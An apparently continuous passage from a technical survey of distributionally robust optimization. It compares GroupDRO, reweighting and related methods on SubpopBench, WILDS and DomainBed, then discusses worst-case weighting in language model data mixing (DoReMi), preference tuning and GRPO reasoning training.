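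A small gap doesn't guarantee good treatment of either group. In the noisy example, DRO's prediction of 0.65 has no gap and an average loss of 0.4225, while a prediction of 0.5 has a gap of 0.30 but an average loss of only 0.28.

### Choosing a point during training

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* builds an adjustable compromise into the training objective. For $G$ groups, it subtracts a penalty from the weighted loss when the group weights $q$ move away from equality:

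$$\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{G}q_gL_g(\theta)-\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big(q_g-\frac1G\Big)^2\Big\}.$$

In the noisy example, the solution is

$$c=\frac{1.3+\eta}{2(1+\eta)}.$$

With $\eta=0$ this value is 0.65, the same as DRO's. It falls to 0.575 at $\eta=1$ and approaches 0.5 as $\eta$ grows. Increasing the penalty therefore moves the model from worst-case training toward equal weights for all groups. The value never reaches ERM's 0.1, because ERM weights groups by their size.

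Practitioners usually choose $\eta$ by training a model for each candidate value. The proposed method instead learns $\eta$ during training. An inner optimization fits the last layer to the training data, and an outer optimization adjusts $\eta$ and the rest of the network to reduce the worst group's loss on validation data. A designer who also cares about average performance would need a different outer objective.

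Another approach starts from an ERM model and corrects it slightly. MARLA, the method in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, freezes the network and gives more weight to held-out examples where the network assigned the correct label a low probability. It finds the few directions in feature space along which these examples vary most, and adjusts the class scores only along those directions. Without group labels for training or validation, it had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. It kept an average accuracy of 95.2% on CelebA, and raised worst-group accuracy by 6.1 points over ERM on MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records.

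The same work proves that protecting the groups on the designer's list can raise the loss on a group missing from it. However a population is divided into groups, there is at least one group such that, if it is omitted, either ERM already solves the DRO problem for the remaining groups or some DRO solution has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group. Suppose that the original example also contained a few unlabelled people whose correct output was −0.5. Moving the prediction from 0.1 to 0.5 to protect group B would raise their loss from 0.36 to 1.00, and this increase would not appear in the average or worst-group loss over A and B.

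## Do robust objectives beat simpler methods?

Papers that propose a robust method usually report that it beats other methods, but they differ in their datasets, tuning and rules for choosing the final model. Several groups have therefore built benchmarks that run many methods under the same conditions. SubpopBench covers subpopulation shift, DomainBed covers domain shift, and WILDS covers both. On subpopulation shift, GroupDRO does much better than ERM but no better on average than giving every group equal weight. On domain shift, it rarely beats ERM and sometimes does clearly worse.

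### SubpopBench

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. The datasets include Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, as well as chest X-rays, clinical notes and photographs of animals and objects in different surroundings. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random settings and reran the best one with three random seeds.

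They treat each input as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which define the class, and attributes $a$, such as the background. The probability of a label then has three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The first factor stays the same under the shifts they study. The second changes when an attribute is correlated with a class in training but not in testing (a spurious correlation), or when some attribute values are rare in training (attribute imbalance). The third changes when some classes are rare (class imbalance). In the hardest case, attribute generalisation, the test data contain attribute values that never occurred in training, or never occurred with the same class.

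Earlier sections described ERM, GroupDRO, CVaR training, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining, which here uses balanced held-out data. The two fixed-weight methods are reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a weight that is larger for smaller groups, and resampling, which samples every group equally often. LISA trains on blends of two examples, paired so that the attribute becomes less useful for predicting the label.

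*Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jeong, Kahng and Kim, 2025) lists worst-group accuracies for eight of the datasets. On at least six, its figures for the methods above equal those that Yang and colleagues obtained with group labels, choosing models by worst-group accuracy on the test set. The figures therefore show what each method can reach with ideal model selection. The last column gives the mean over the same eight datasets, calculated from the results of Yang and colleagues, when neither the training nor the validation data have group labels. Methods that need groups then use the classes instead. All figures are percentages.

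| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Mean of eight datasets | Mean without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 66.8 | 57.6 | 55.4 |
| CVaR | 75.5 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 54.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 72.0 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0 | 90.4 | 68.5 | 66.2 | 64.1 |
| GroupDRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| Resampling | 77.7 | 87.4 | 72.3 | 67.8 | 61.2 |
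| Reweighting | 86.9 | 89.7 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 59.3 |
| LISA | 88.7 | 86.5 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 55.5 |

The multi-expert method that Jeong and colleagues propose, which has its own section below, averages 69.5%.

### How much of the gain is just balancing?

GroupDRO gains almost ten points over ERM, but reweighting with fixed weights gains eleven. Most of GroupDRO's benefit on these datasets therefore seems to come from preventing large groups from dominating the loss. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi et al., 2022) reaches much the same conclusion.

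Reweighting's 1.3-point lead over GroupDRO is weak evidence that fixed weights are better, because the lead shrinks to about 0.2 points without Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, reweighting and resampling also differ from each other by 9.2 points. Both give every group the same total weight in the expected loss, so a gap that large must come from the details of training.

The comparison may also understate how well GroupDRO can perform. Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% on Waterbirds with strong regularisation and an adjustment for group size, far above the 78.6% here. Yang and colleagues varied the learning rate, the batch size and the step size of GroupDRO's weights, but not the penalty on the parameters.

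GroupDRO beats reweighting by 7.2 points and resampling by 3.7 on MultiNLI, where Sagawa and colleagues also found its clearest advantage over fixed weights. Equal weights solve the worst-case problem only if they leave the hardest groups with equal losses. When some groups are harder as well as rarer, weights that respond to the losses can do better. Both approaches need the same group labels, so it makes sense to try balancing first and use GroupDRO if the losses remain unequal.

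Last-layer retraining would rank higher without NICO++, a dataset of 60 classes in six kinds of surroundings. It scored 23.7% there, compared with 37.6% for ERM. This score is noisy because it is determined by the worst of several hundred small groups.

Yang and colleagues also trained the features and the final classifier separately, balancing the data for either one or the other. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ERM.

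| Type of shift | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

An ERM network trained on a dataset with a spurious correlation apparently learns useful features but combines them badly in its last layer, which explains why retraining that layer works so well on Waterbirds and CelebA. Neither kind of balancing helped with attributes missing from training.

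Raising worst-group accuracy can worsen other measures. On CelebA, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but worst-class precision fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. Precision is the share of predictions for a class that are correct, and worst-class precision is the lowest such share among the classes. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower worst-class precision. For a diagnostic model, that could mean fewer missed illnesses but more false alarms.

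### Choosing a model without group labels

The ranking changes when neither training nor model selection uses group labels (last column of the first table). LISA falls from first place to the level of ERM, because it needs attributes to select which examples to mix and reduces to ordinary Mixup without them. CVaR and Just Train Twice, which never use group labels in training, fall slightly below ERM.

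Last-layer retraining moves to first place, helped by its 89.0% on Waterbirds. The method sees no background labels, but it refits the last layer on the Waterbirds validation set, which is already balanced by background. This balance probably explains much of the result. A hospital or company whose held-out data are as skewed as its training data would not have this advantage.

Yang and colleagues tested 14 rules that choose when to stop training without using group labels. They measured how much worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with the best stopping point for the test set. Choosing the highest overall validation accuracy lost 10.2 points on average across the 12 datasets, and 30.9 on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset. Choosing the highest accuracy on the worst class lost 2.4 points on average and 0.4 on CheXpert.

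This is consistent with the result of Zhai and colleagues that no rule is guaranteed to beat average accuracy when nothing is known about the groups. Worst-class accuracy works well if the neglected group belongs to a neglected class, as blond men do in CelebA. If a small group belonged to an easy majority class, its errors would barely affect that class's accuracy, so the rule would not detect them.

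### WILDS

Many earlier benchmarks used artificial shifts, such as recoloured digits or pasted backgrounds. Koh and colleagues instead collected ten datasets from real applications in which ERM performs much worse after the shift. They selected models on a validation set from domains that appear in neither the training nor the test data. For example, iWildCam uses wildlife photographs from 243 cameras for training, 32 others for validation and 48 more for testing.

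Higher figures are better in every row of the table.

| Dataset | Domains | Measure | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | cameras | macro F1 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | hospitals | accuracy | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | laboratory batches | accuracy | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | molecular scaffolds | average precision | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | places and times | accuracy | 51.2 | 47.9 |
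| CivilComments | demographic groups | worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | years and regions | worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | countries, urban or rural | worst correlation | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | reviewers | 10th-percentile accuracy | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | code repositories | accuracy | 67.9 | 65.9 |

GroupDRO performed best only on CivilComments, the one dataset with a pure subpopulation shift. The other nine all involve new domains. The differences on Camelyon17, Amazon and FMoW are smaller than the variation between runs or close to it, but those on iWildCam, RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA are much larger. Two methods designed to make features similar across domains also did not clearly improve on ERM outside CivilComments.

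Shifts can also interact. On FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, the gap in accuracy between regions appeared only when the model was tested on later years. A developer who compared regions using images from the training years would not have seen the gap.

The groups on which a model performs worst can make up most of the data. Koh and colleagues also used records of New York police stops to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon actually had one. Performance was worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, and training models on the worst-served groups did not reduce the disparity. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data for these groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. GroupDRO would keep adding weight to such a group without being able to lower its loss much.

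### Why GroupDRO can do worse than ERM on new domains

A new camera, with its own background, lighting and animals, is unlikely to match any mixture of the training cameras, so GroupDRO's limit on the loss probably does not apply to it. Fitting the model more closely to the hardest training camera can then make it worse on the new one, as happened with the unlisted people in the previous section.

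On iWildCam, however, most of GroupDRO's disadvantage relative to ERM was already present on new photographs from the training cameras, where its macro F1 was 37.5, compared with 47.0 for ERM. Moving to new cameras lowered both scores by similar proportions, 36% for GroupDRO and 34% for ERM.

One likely cause is that the data are divided unevenly among cameras, which have between 1 and 8,494 photographs each, with a median of 194. GroupDRO samples every camera equally often, so it repeats the few images from some cameras many times and uses far fewer of the images from others. It may also give more weight to cameras whose pictures are dark or wrongly labelled. Macro F1 averages the scores of all species, so it is sensitive to mistakes on rare ones. GroupDRO's accuracy on new cameras was 72.7% and ERM's was 71.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

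### Extrapolating beyond mixtures

Risk extrapolation, which the introduction mentioned briefly, tries to protect against domains outside the mixtures by allowing negative weights. Let the weights of $m$ domains sum to one, with none below $-\lambda$. The worst choice gives $-\lambda$ to every domain except the one with the highest loss, which receives the rest. The objective is therefore

$$\min_\theta\ \Big\{(1+m\lambda)\max_g L_g(\theta)-\lambda\sum_{g=1}^{m}L_g(\theta)\Big\}.$$

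With $\lambda=0$, this is GroupDRO. A larger $\lambda$ penalises differences between the losses more heavily.

The cow photographs from the introduction show what this can achieve. Suppose one model recognises cows by the grass and misses every cow that isn't on grass, while a second uses the animal's shape and misses 22% of cows on any background.

| | Source 1 (90% on grass) | Source 2 (80% on grass) | Objective with $\lambda=1$ | Seaside (10% on grass) |
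|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Shape model | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

ERM and GroupDRO both choose the grass model because its average and worst losses are lower than the shape model's. Risk extrapolation chooses the shape model for any $\lambda$ above 0.2 because its objective extends the trend in loss between the two sources. With $\lambda=7$, the weights on the source losses are −7 and 8, and the grass model's objective equals its seaside loss of 0.90.

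The example works because the seaside differs from the training sources in the same way that they differ from each other. A new hospital may differ from the training hospitals in some other way, and then we can infer little about it from the trend between them.

A simpler version of the method minimises the sum of the domain losses plus a multiple of their variance. In the Camelyon17 results that Jeong and colleagues compiled, it reached 71.5%, compared with 70.8% for ERM and 68.4% for GroupDRO. The standard deviations between runs were 7 to 8 points, so these differences are not evidence of a real advantage.

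### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods on seven image datasets. Two consist of altered handwritten digits. The others include PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from different places). They held out each domain in turn and trained on the rest, trying 20 random settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

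They argue that a method for new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because no validation data from the test domain are available. They compared three rules:

- Training-domain validation uses held-out examples from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without one of the training domains, tests on it, and repeats this for each of them.
- Oracle selection uses labelled examples from the test domain, so it is useful only for analysis.

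The table shows average accuracy (%) on the held-out domains. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, and MMD matches their distributions more generally. IRM looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
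| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

No method beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. ERM also exceeded the best previously published averages on four datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute these gains to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. They do not rule out that the same improvements could help other methods.

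Most of GroupDRO's deficit comes from DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. On the other six datasets, the two differed by 0.4 points on average.

The rule for selecting models strongly affects how the methods rank, whereas the choice of method has less effect on the scores. IRM ranks eighth of the nine methods under training-domain validation but second under oracle selection, mainly because its score on Colored MNIST rises from 51.8% to 70.2%. In that dataset, colour helps to predict the label in training but misleads in testing. Models that use colour do better on validation data from the training domains, so training-domain validation can discard models that ignore colour.

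Koh and colleagues found that validating on additional domains worked as well as validating on the training domains, or better, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that leaving out whole domains for validation worked worse. The number of domains may explain the difference. WILDS datasets often have dozens or thousands, so a few additional ones are a reasonable sample of the domains that may appear at test time. In PACS, the single domain left out for validation might be sketches while the test domain is photographs.

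### What pretraining changes

Yang and colleagues also repeated some experiments with networks pretrained on different data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for vision transformers of the same size, without group labels. ImageNet consists of labelled photographs, SWAG uses Instagram pictures with their hashtags as labels, and CLIP learns from images paired with text.

| Pretraining | Images | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, last-layer retraining | CheXpert, ERM | CheXpert, last-layer retraining |
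|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 49.4 | 81.2 | 40.4 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 69.9 | 88.9 | 47.5 | 71.3 |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 82.7 | 88.6 | 52.5 | 71.3 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 400 million | 26.5 | 77.4 | 42.2 | 70.4 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 45.2 | 78.4 | 49.2 | 69.7 |

With the first three kinds of pretraining, ERM gained 33 points on Waterbirds as the data grew. Last-layer retraining's advantage over ERM shrank from 32 points to 6, and ERM overtook Just Train Twice. A comparison of robust methods on a weakly pretrained network may therefore not hold for a more strongly pretrained one.

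More pretraining data is not enough by itself. Both CLIP models did worse on Waterbirds under ERM than the model pretrained on ImageNet-1K. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and was pretrained on much more text, but it reached 61.0% on CivilComments under ERM, compared with 65.6% for BERT. Pretraining on everyday pictures also did little to reduce the need for balancing on chest X-rays, where last-layer retraining stayed about 19 points ahead of ERM even with SWAG.

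Under domain shift, pretraining can matter more than the training objective. In the Camelyon17 results of Jeong and colleagues, ERM's accuracy rose from 70.8% without pretraining to 84.2% with ImageNet pretraining. A new method that starts from a pretrained network should therefore be compared with ERM's 84.2%, not with GroupDRO's 68.4%, which was obtained without pretraining.

Some work from 2026, such as MARLA in the previous section, therefore leaves most of a pretrained network unchanged and makes a small robust correction at the end. However, the Llama experiments of Fodeh and colleagues showed that stronger pretraining does not make GroupDRO itself safe to use.

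Large pretrained models also make the older benchmarks harder to interpret. DomainBed withholds sketches or cartoons from fine-tuning, but a pretraining set of billions of web images probably includes many of both. The test may then be closer to a subpopulation shift, in which a familiar kind of image becomes more common, than to a shift to a new domain. High accuracy on such a test is weak evidence about performance on domains missing from the pretraining data, such as images from a new medical scanner.

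## Worst-case weighting in language model training

GroupDRO can help developers choose how much of each text source to include in a language model's training data, if they treat sources such as web pages, code and scientific papers as groups. Later in training, the groups may be types of user or problem. In several of these studies, average performance rose along with worst-group performance, but few tested the models on domains absent from training.

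### Topics in reviews and news

The usual measure of a language model's error is perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per word. A perplexity of 32 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice between 32 equally likely next words.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) showed in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* that additional training text can make a model worse. A model trained on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on other Yelp reviews. When they added nine times as many sentences from news stories, the perplexity rose to 43.

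CVaR over individual sentences made matters much worse, with perplexity above 80, because the hardest sentences were often garbled text. They therefore used an automatic clustering method to sort the sentences into ten topics, and allowed only the proportions of the topics to change. If topic $z$ has share $p_z$ of the training data, their objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \sum_z q_z\big(L_z(\theta)-H_z\big)\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le q_z\le\frac{p_z}{\alpha},\quad \sum_z q_z=1.$$

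Here $L_z$ is the average loss on the topic and $H_z$ is an estimate of how unpredictable its text is, so the difference is a form of excess loss. The estimate comes from a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. Without subtracting $H_z$, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews.

This method, topic CVaR, reduced perplexity on Yelp by 5.5 points, reversing half of the increase caused by the added news. It also reduced perplexity by about 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. This is a mild domain shift, since hotel and restaurant reviews have much in common.

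The method performs worse than ordinary training when it guards against a shift that does not occur. With $\alpha=0.2$ and only Yelp reviews in the training data, its perplexity on Yelp was about 2 points higher. On the mixed data, ordinary training remained better on common news sentences.

### How DoReMi chooses a data mixture

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used GroupDRO to find good proportions for the training data and discarded the robust model itself. The method has three steps:

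1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture of the domains.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with GroupDRO, using its excess loss over the reference model, and average the domain weights over all training steps.
3. Sample a new dataset in these proportions and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

In the second step, the algorithm computes the excess loss of domain $i$ from the $N_i$ tokens (words or pieces of words) that the batch contains from that domain:

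$$\lambda_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\max\{\ell_{\theta,j}-\ell_{\text{ref},j},\,0\}.$$

The terms $\ell_{\theta,j}$ and $\ell_{\text{ref},j}$ are the proxy and reference models' losses on token $j$. The algorithm updates the domain weights as GroupDRO does, with $\lambda_i$ in place of the group's loss, and mixes in 0.1% of equal weighting so that no domain's weight falls to zero.

The reference loss is used as an estimate of the lowest achievable loss, so random strings gain little weight. So does text that the proxy already predicts well. The weight goes to domains that the reference model predicts better than the proxy does.

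In the main experiment, both small models had 280 million parameters and the large one had 8 billion. Training the small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one. The data came from The Pile, a text collection with 22 domains. The share of Pile-CC, a set of web pages, rose from 11% to 61%, and the share of biomedical papers from PubMed Central fell from 10.7% to 0.5%.

The table compares 8-billion-parameter models trained on The Pile's default mixture and on mixtures from proxy models of four sizes. The losses are logarithms of perplexity.

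| Source of the weights | Worst-domain loss | Average loss | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default mixture | 1.71 | 1.64 | 20.0% |
| 70M proxy | 1.63 | 1.53 | 21.1% |
| 150M proxy | 1.56 | 1.52 | 22.5% |
| 280M proxy | 1.46 | 1.40 | 26.6% |
| 1B proxy | 1.58 | 1.54 | 22.4% |

With the 280M proxy, the loss fell in all 22 domains. The large model needed 75,000 steps to reach the accuracy it reached after 200,000 steps on the default mixture, a speed-up of about 2.6 times. Even including the training of the small models, the total computation was less than half that needed with the default mixture.

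The losses are measured on new text from the same 22 domains. The five tasks, which test question answering and word prediction, were not used to set the weights, so the gain in accuracy suggests that the benefit extends beyond the training objective. But they are not a clean test of new domains, because tasks such as TriviaQA draw on Wikipedia, which is one of the 22.

The result also looks more like a general improvement than a gain specific to a neglected domain. Losses ranged from 1.58 to 1.71 across domains under the default mixture and from 1.35 to 1.46 under DoReMi's, so the spread hardly changed. The 6.5-point gain in accuracy was the largest among four proxy models, and the other three gave gains of 1.1 to 2.5 points. The 1B proxy also produced a very different mixture, with 33% from another web collection and 12% from Pile-CC.

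### Why every domain can improve

In the earlier example with a single prediction, helping one group necessarily hurt the other. A large language model can often identify a text's source from its content, so its domains conflict less. The limit on the number of training examples then matters more, and some domains need fewer examples than others.

Xie and colleagues illustrate this with three domains that use a vocabulary of three words. The first always produces the same word, the second produces the words with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third produces them equally often. A simple model estimates these probabilities by counting, starting from a guess that all words are equally likely. If the guess counts as one observation, the expected squared error after $n$ samples is

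$$\frac{nH+\Delta}{(n+1)^2},$$

where $H$ measures the randomness of the domain and $\Delta$ is the squared distance between the guess and the truth. DoReMi gave the domains weights of 39%, 61% and 0. The table applies the formula to 500 samples, with errors in hundred-thousandths.

| Domain | $H$ | $\Delta$ | Error, equal weights | Error, DoReMi's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same word | 0 | 0.667 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
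| Probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.207 | 273 | 150 |
| All words equally likely | 0.667 | 0 | 395 | 0 |

The model does best on the third domain with no samples from it, because the initial guess is already right and samples only add noise. Real text never fits this case exactly, but Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very random domains still need less data, and that what the model learns from the remaining domains carries over to them.

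The robust proxy models themselves were less successful. At 1 billion parameters, the proxy had a worst-domain loss of 2.11 and an average loss of 2.02, compared with 1.94 and 1.87 for ordinary training on the default mixture. A new model of the same size, trained in the ordinary way on data sampled according to the proxy's weights, reached 1.92 and 1.83. Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying losses by weights works less well than sampling the data in the same proportions.

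Subtracting the reference loss was essential. When the method used the proxy's absolute loss instead, the resulting mixture raised the worst-domain loss of a 280M-parameter model from 2.39 to 2.66.

### Later tests of DoReMi

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared DoReMi with the simplest alternative, sampling every source equally often. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, another collection of training text. The table shows the test perplexity averaged over the sources in each combination.

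| Sources | Equal mixing | DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, Stack Exchange | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Code, web text | 36.0 | 41.3 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.2 | 47.0 |
| Scientific papers, books, Stack Exchange | 35.1 | 34.7 |
| Web text, code, Wikipedia | 41.6 | 48.5 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | 27.1 |

DoReMi did better than equal mixing in three of six cases, by at most 0.4 points, and worse in the other three, by up to 6.9. It also required two extra training runs. Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption in DoReMi's update that training on one source reduces the loss on that source alone. Their method trains briefly on different mixtures during the run and measures how each source affects the others. It beat equal mixing in all six cases, by 0.27 points on average.

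These models are much smaller than those of Xie and colleagues, and the baseline is different. The large gains on The Pile were relative to a mixture that the dataset's creators had chosen by hand. Xie and colleagues also tested DoReMi against equal mixing on GLaM, a dataset with eight domains, where the first round only matched the baseline's accuracy. A second round, with a reference model trained using the first round's domain weights, matched a mixture that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. A developer considering DoReMi should therefore try equal mixing first.

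Another objection is the amount of computation required. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that DoReMi's search took more than 87 times as much computation as the paper's own method, and that DoReMi's weights fluctuated strongly during training.

*GRAPE* (2025) keeps the worst-case objective but applies it to a list of target tasks. It measures how fast the loss on each task is falling, relative to its current level, and chooses the mixture of training domains that most helps the slowest task. Unlike DoReMi, it requires knowing the target tasks in advance. For robots that learn from recorded demonstrations, *ProMix* (2026) uses a proxy and a reference model much as DoReMi does, and reports a higher average success rate than equal mixing. Without the reference model, the weight became concentrated on a single domain.

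### Groups of people with different preferences

After pretraining, developers often tune a language model on pairs of answers that people have compared. Minimising the average loss over these pairs favours the preferences of the largest group. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead minimise the loss for whichever group has the highest loss.

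They start from direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, let

$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model under training and $\pi_0$ is the model before tuning. With $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and a constant $\beta$ that controls how strongly training holds the model near $\pi_0$, the group-robust objective is

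$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ \mathbb E_{g}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta h)\big].$$

The prompt also includes the annotator's group, so the model can answer the same question differently for different groups. This removes much of the conflict between the groups, but someone must supply the group when the model is used.

In their main experiment, Ramesh and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country contributed between 309 and 712 questions. For each question, they treated the country's most popular answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. They used the squared-loss variant of the objective, with loss $(h-1/(2\beta))^2$. Across five runs, robust training gave a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than the same method without group weights, and it narrowed the gap between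 countries.

All five countries were in the training data, so the experiment does not test performance on unseen countries. The comparison also focuses on the worst group and does not show how average performance changed. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the objective may lower average performance, and they expect little benefit when groups are equally large and equally difficult.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue that a single reward model, which scores answers by predicted human approval, cannot represent people's preferences when they differ enough. They learn several reward models from the data and train the language model to maximise the lowest expected reward across these models.

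### Problem types in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning when a program can check its answers. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program rewards the correct ones, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where "group" means the set of answers to one problem. The preference method in the previous part has the same abbreviation but is unrelated.

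GRPO scores each answer in a set by subtracting the set's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, it scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58. If all four are correct or all are wrong, every score is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training.

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that this creates two difficulties for worst-case weighting. First, the GRPO loss can be the same for a task that the model always fails as for one it has mastered, so they use actual rewards to help set the task weights. Second, a task's weight can differ from its real influence. If two tasks have equal weight, but 80% of the problems in one and 20% in the other produce only zero scores, the first task supplies just a fifth of the useful problems. Their algorithm therefore keeps drawing problems until the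 useful ones match the intended proportions or it reaches a redrawing limit.

Their objective allows the expected rewards $J_k$ of $K$ tasks to differ to an extent that a constant $\varepsilon$ controls:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_z\ \Big\{\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_kJ_k(\theta)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big|z_k-\frac1K\Big|\Big\}.$$

The task weights $z_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. With $\varepsilon=0$, this is GroupDRO with rewards in place of losses. That version put nearly all the weight on whichever task was worst and gave another task almost no weight for long periods. The final algorithm adds up $I_k+\lambda J_k$ for each task, where $I_k$ is the task's latest improvement, and gives more weight to tasks with a low total. A larger $\lambda$ brings it closer to strict worst-case training.

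Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles, logic puzzles and a task of inferring rules from examples. Worst-task and average accuracy were both higher than the baselines'. They then split each task into three levels of difficulty, making nine tasks. With $\lambda=1.2$, accuracy on the worst of these was 46.3%, 16 points above ordinary GRPO and 6 above DAPO, a variant that filters out problems with only zero scores. In this second experiment, average accuracy fell as $\lambda$ rose, showing the usual trade-off between average and worst-case performance.

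A 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, science questions and rule inference scored 12.6 points above DAPO's 25.0% on its worst task. All these tests used new problems from the training tasks. Ramesh and colleagues leave robustness to other tasks for future work.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group problems by difficulty, measured by how often the model has recently solved them, so they need no task labels. Problems move between these bins as the model improves. One method gives more weight to bins with a high average loss. A separate method keeps the weights equal but varies the number of answers per problem, with an average of four. In their analysis, the best number is proportional to the square root of the variance in a bin's gradients, so a bin with nine times the variance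 should get three times as many answers per problem.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 14,100 mathematics problems. The table gives percentages. The third column is the mean over six benchmarks, calculated from the reported scores. AIME, a mathematics competition, has the lowest score of the six in every row. GPQA consists of science questions. The last column gives the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

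| Model | Training | Mean of six | AIME | GPQA | One correct in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | GRPO | 25.8 | 5.4 | 26.4 | 50.7 |
| | Weighted bins | 29.7 | 6.9 | 29.3 | 55.7 |
| | Varied number of answers | 30.0 | 7.5 | 27.7 | 56.1 |
| 4B | GRPO | 38.0 | 11.3 | 35.5 | 56.3 |
| | Weighted bins | 43.6 | 12.9 | 40.9 | 63.7 |
| | Varied number of answers | 43.5 | 14.0 | 38.5 | 62.3 |
| 8B | GRPO | 43.6 | 14.4 | 42.3 | 62.0 |
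| | Weighted bins | 46.9 | 16.0 | 43.8 | 67.6 |
| | Varied number of answers | 46.1 | 15.6 | 43.3 | 67.8 |

Average performance rose for every model. All the training problems were mathematical, so the gains on GPQA are the paper's best evidence of a benefit outside the training domain. But Panaganti and colleagues report each run at its peak checkpoint, which may exaggerate the differences.

They measured worst-group accuracy only in a smaller study on the MATH benchmark. It was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a more standard form of GroupDRO, and 39.6% with their weighting.

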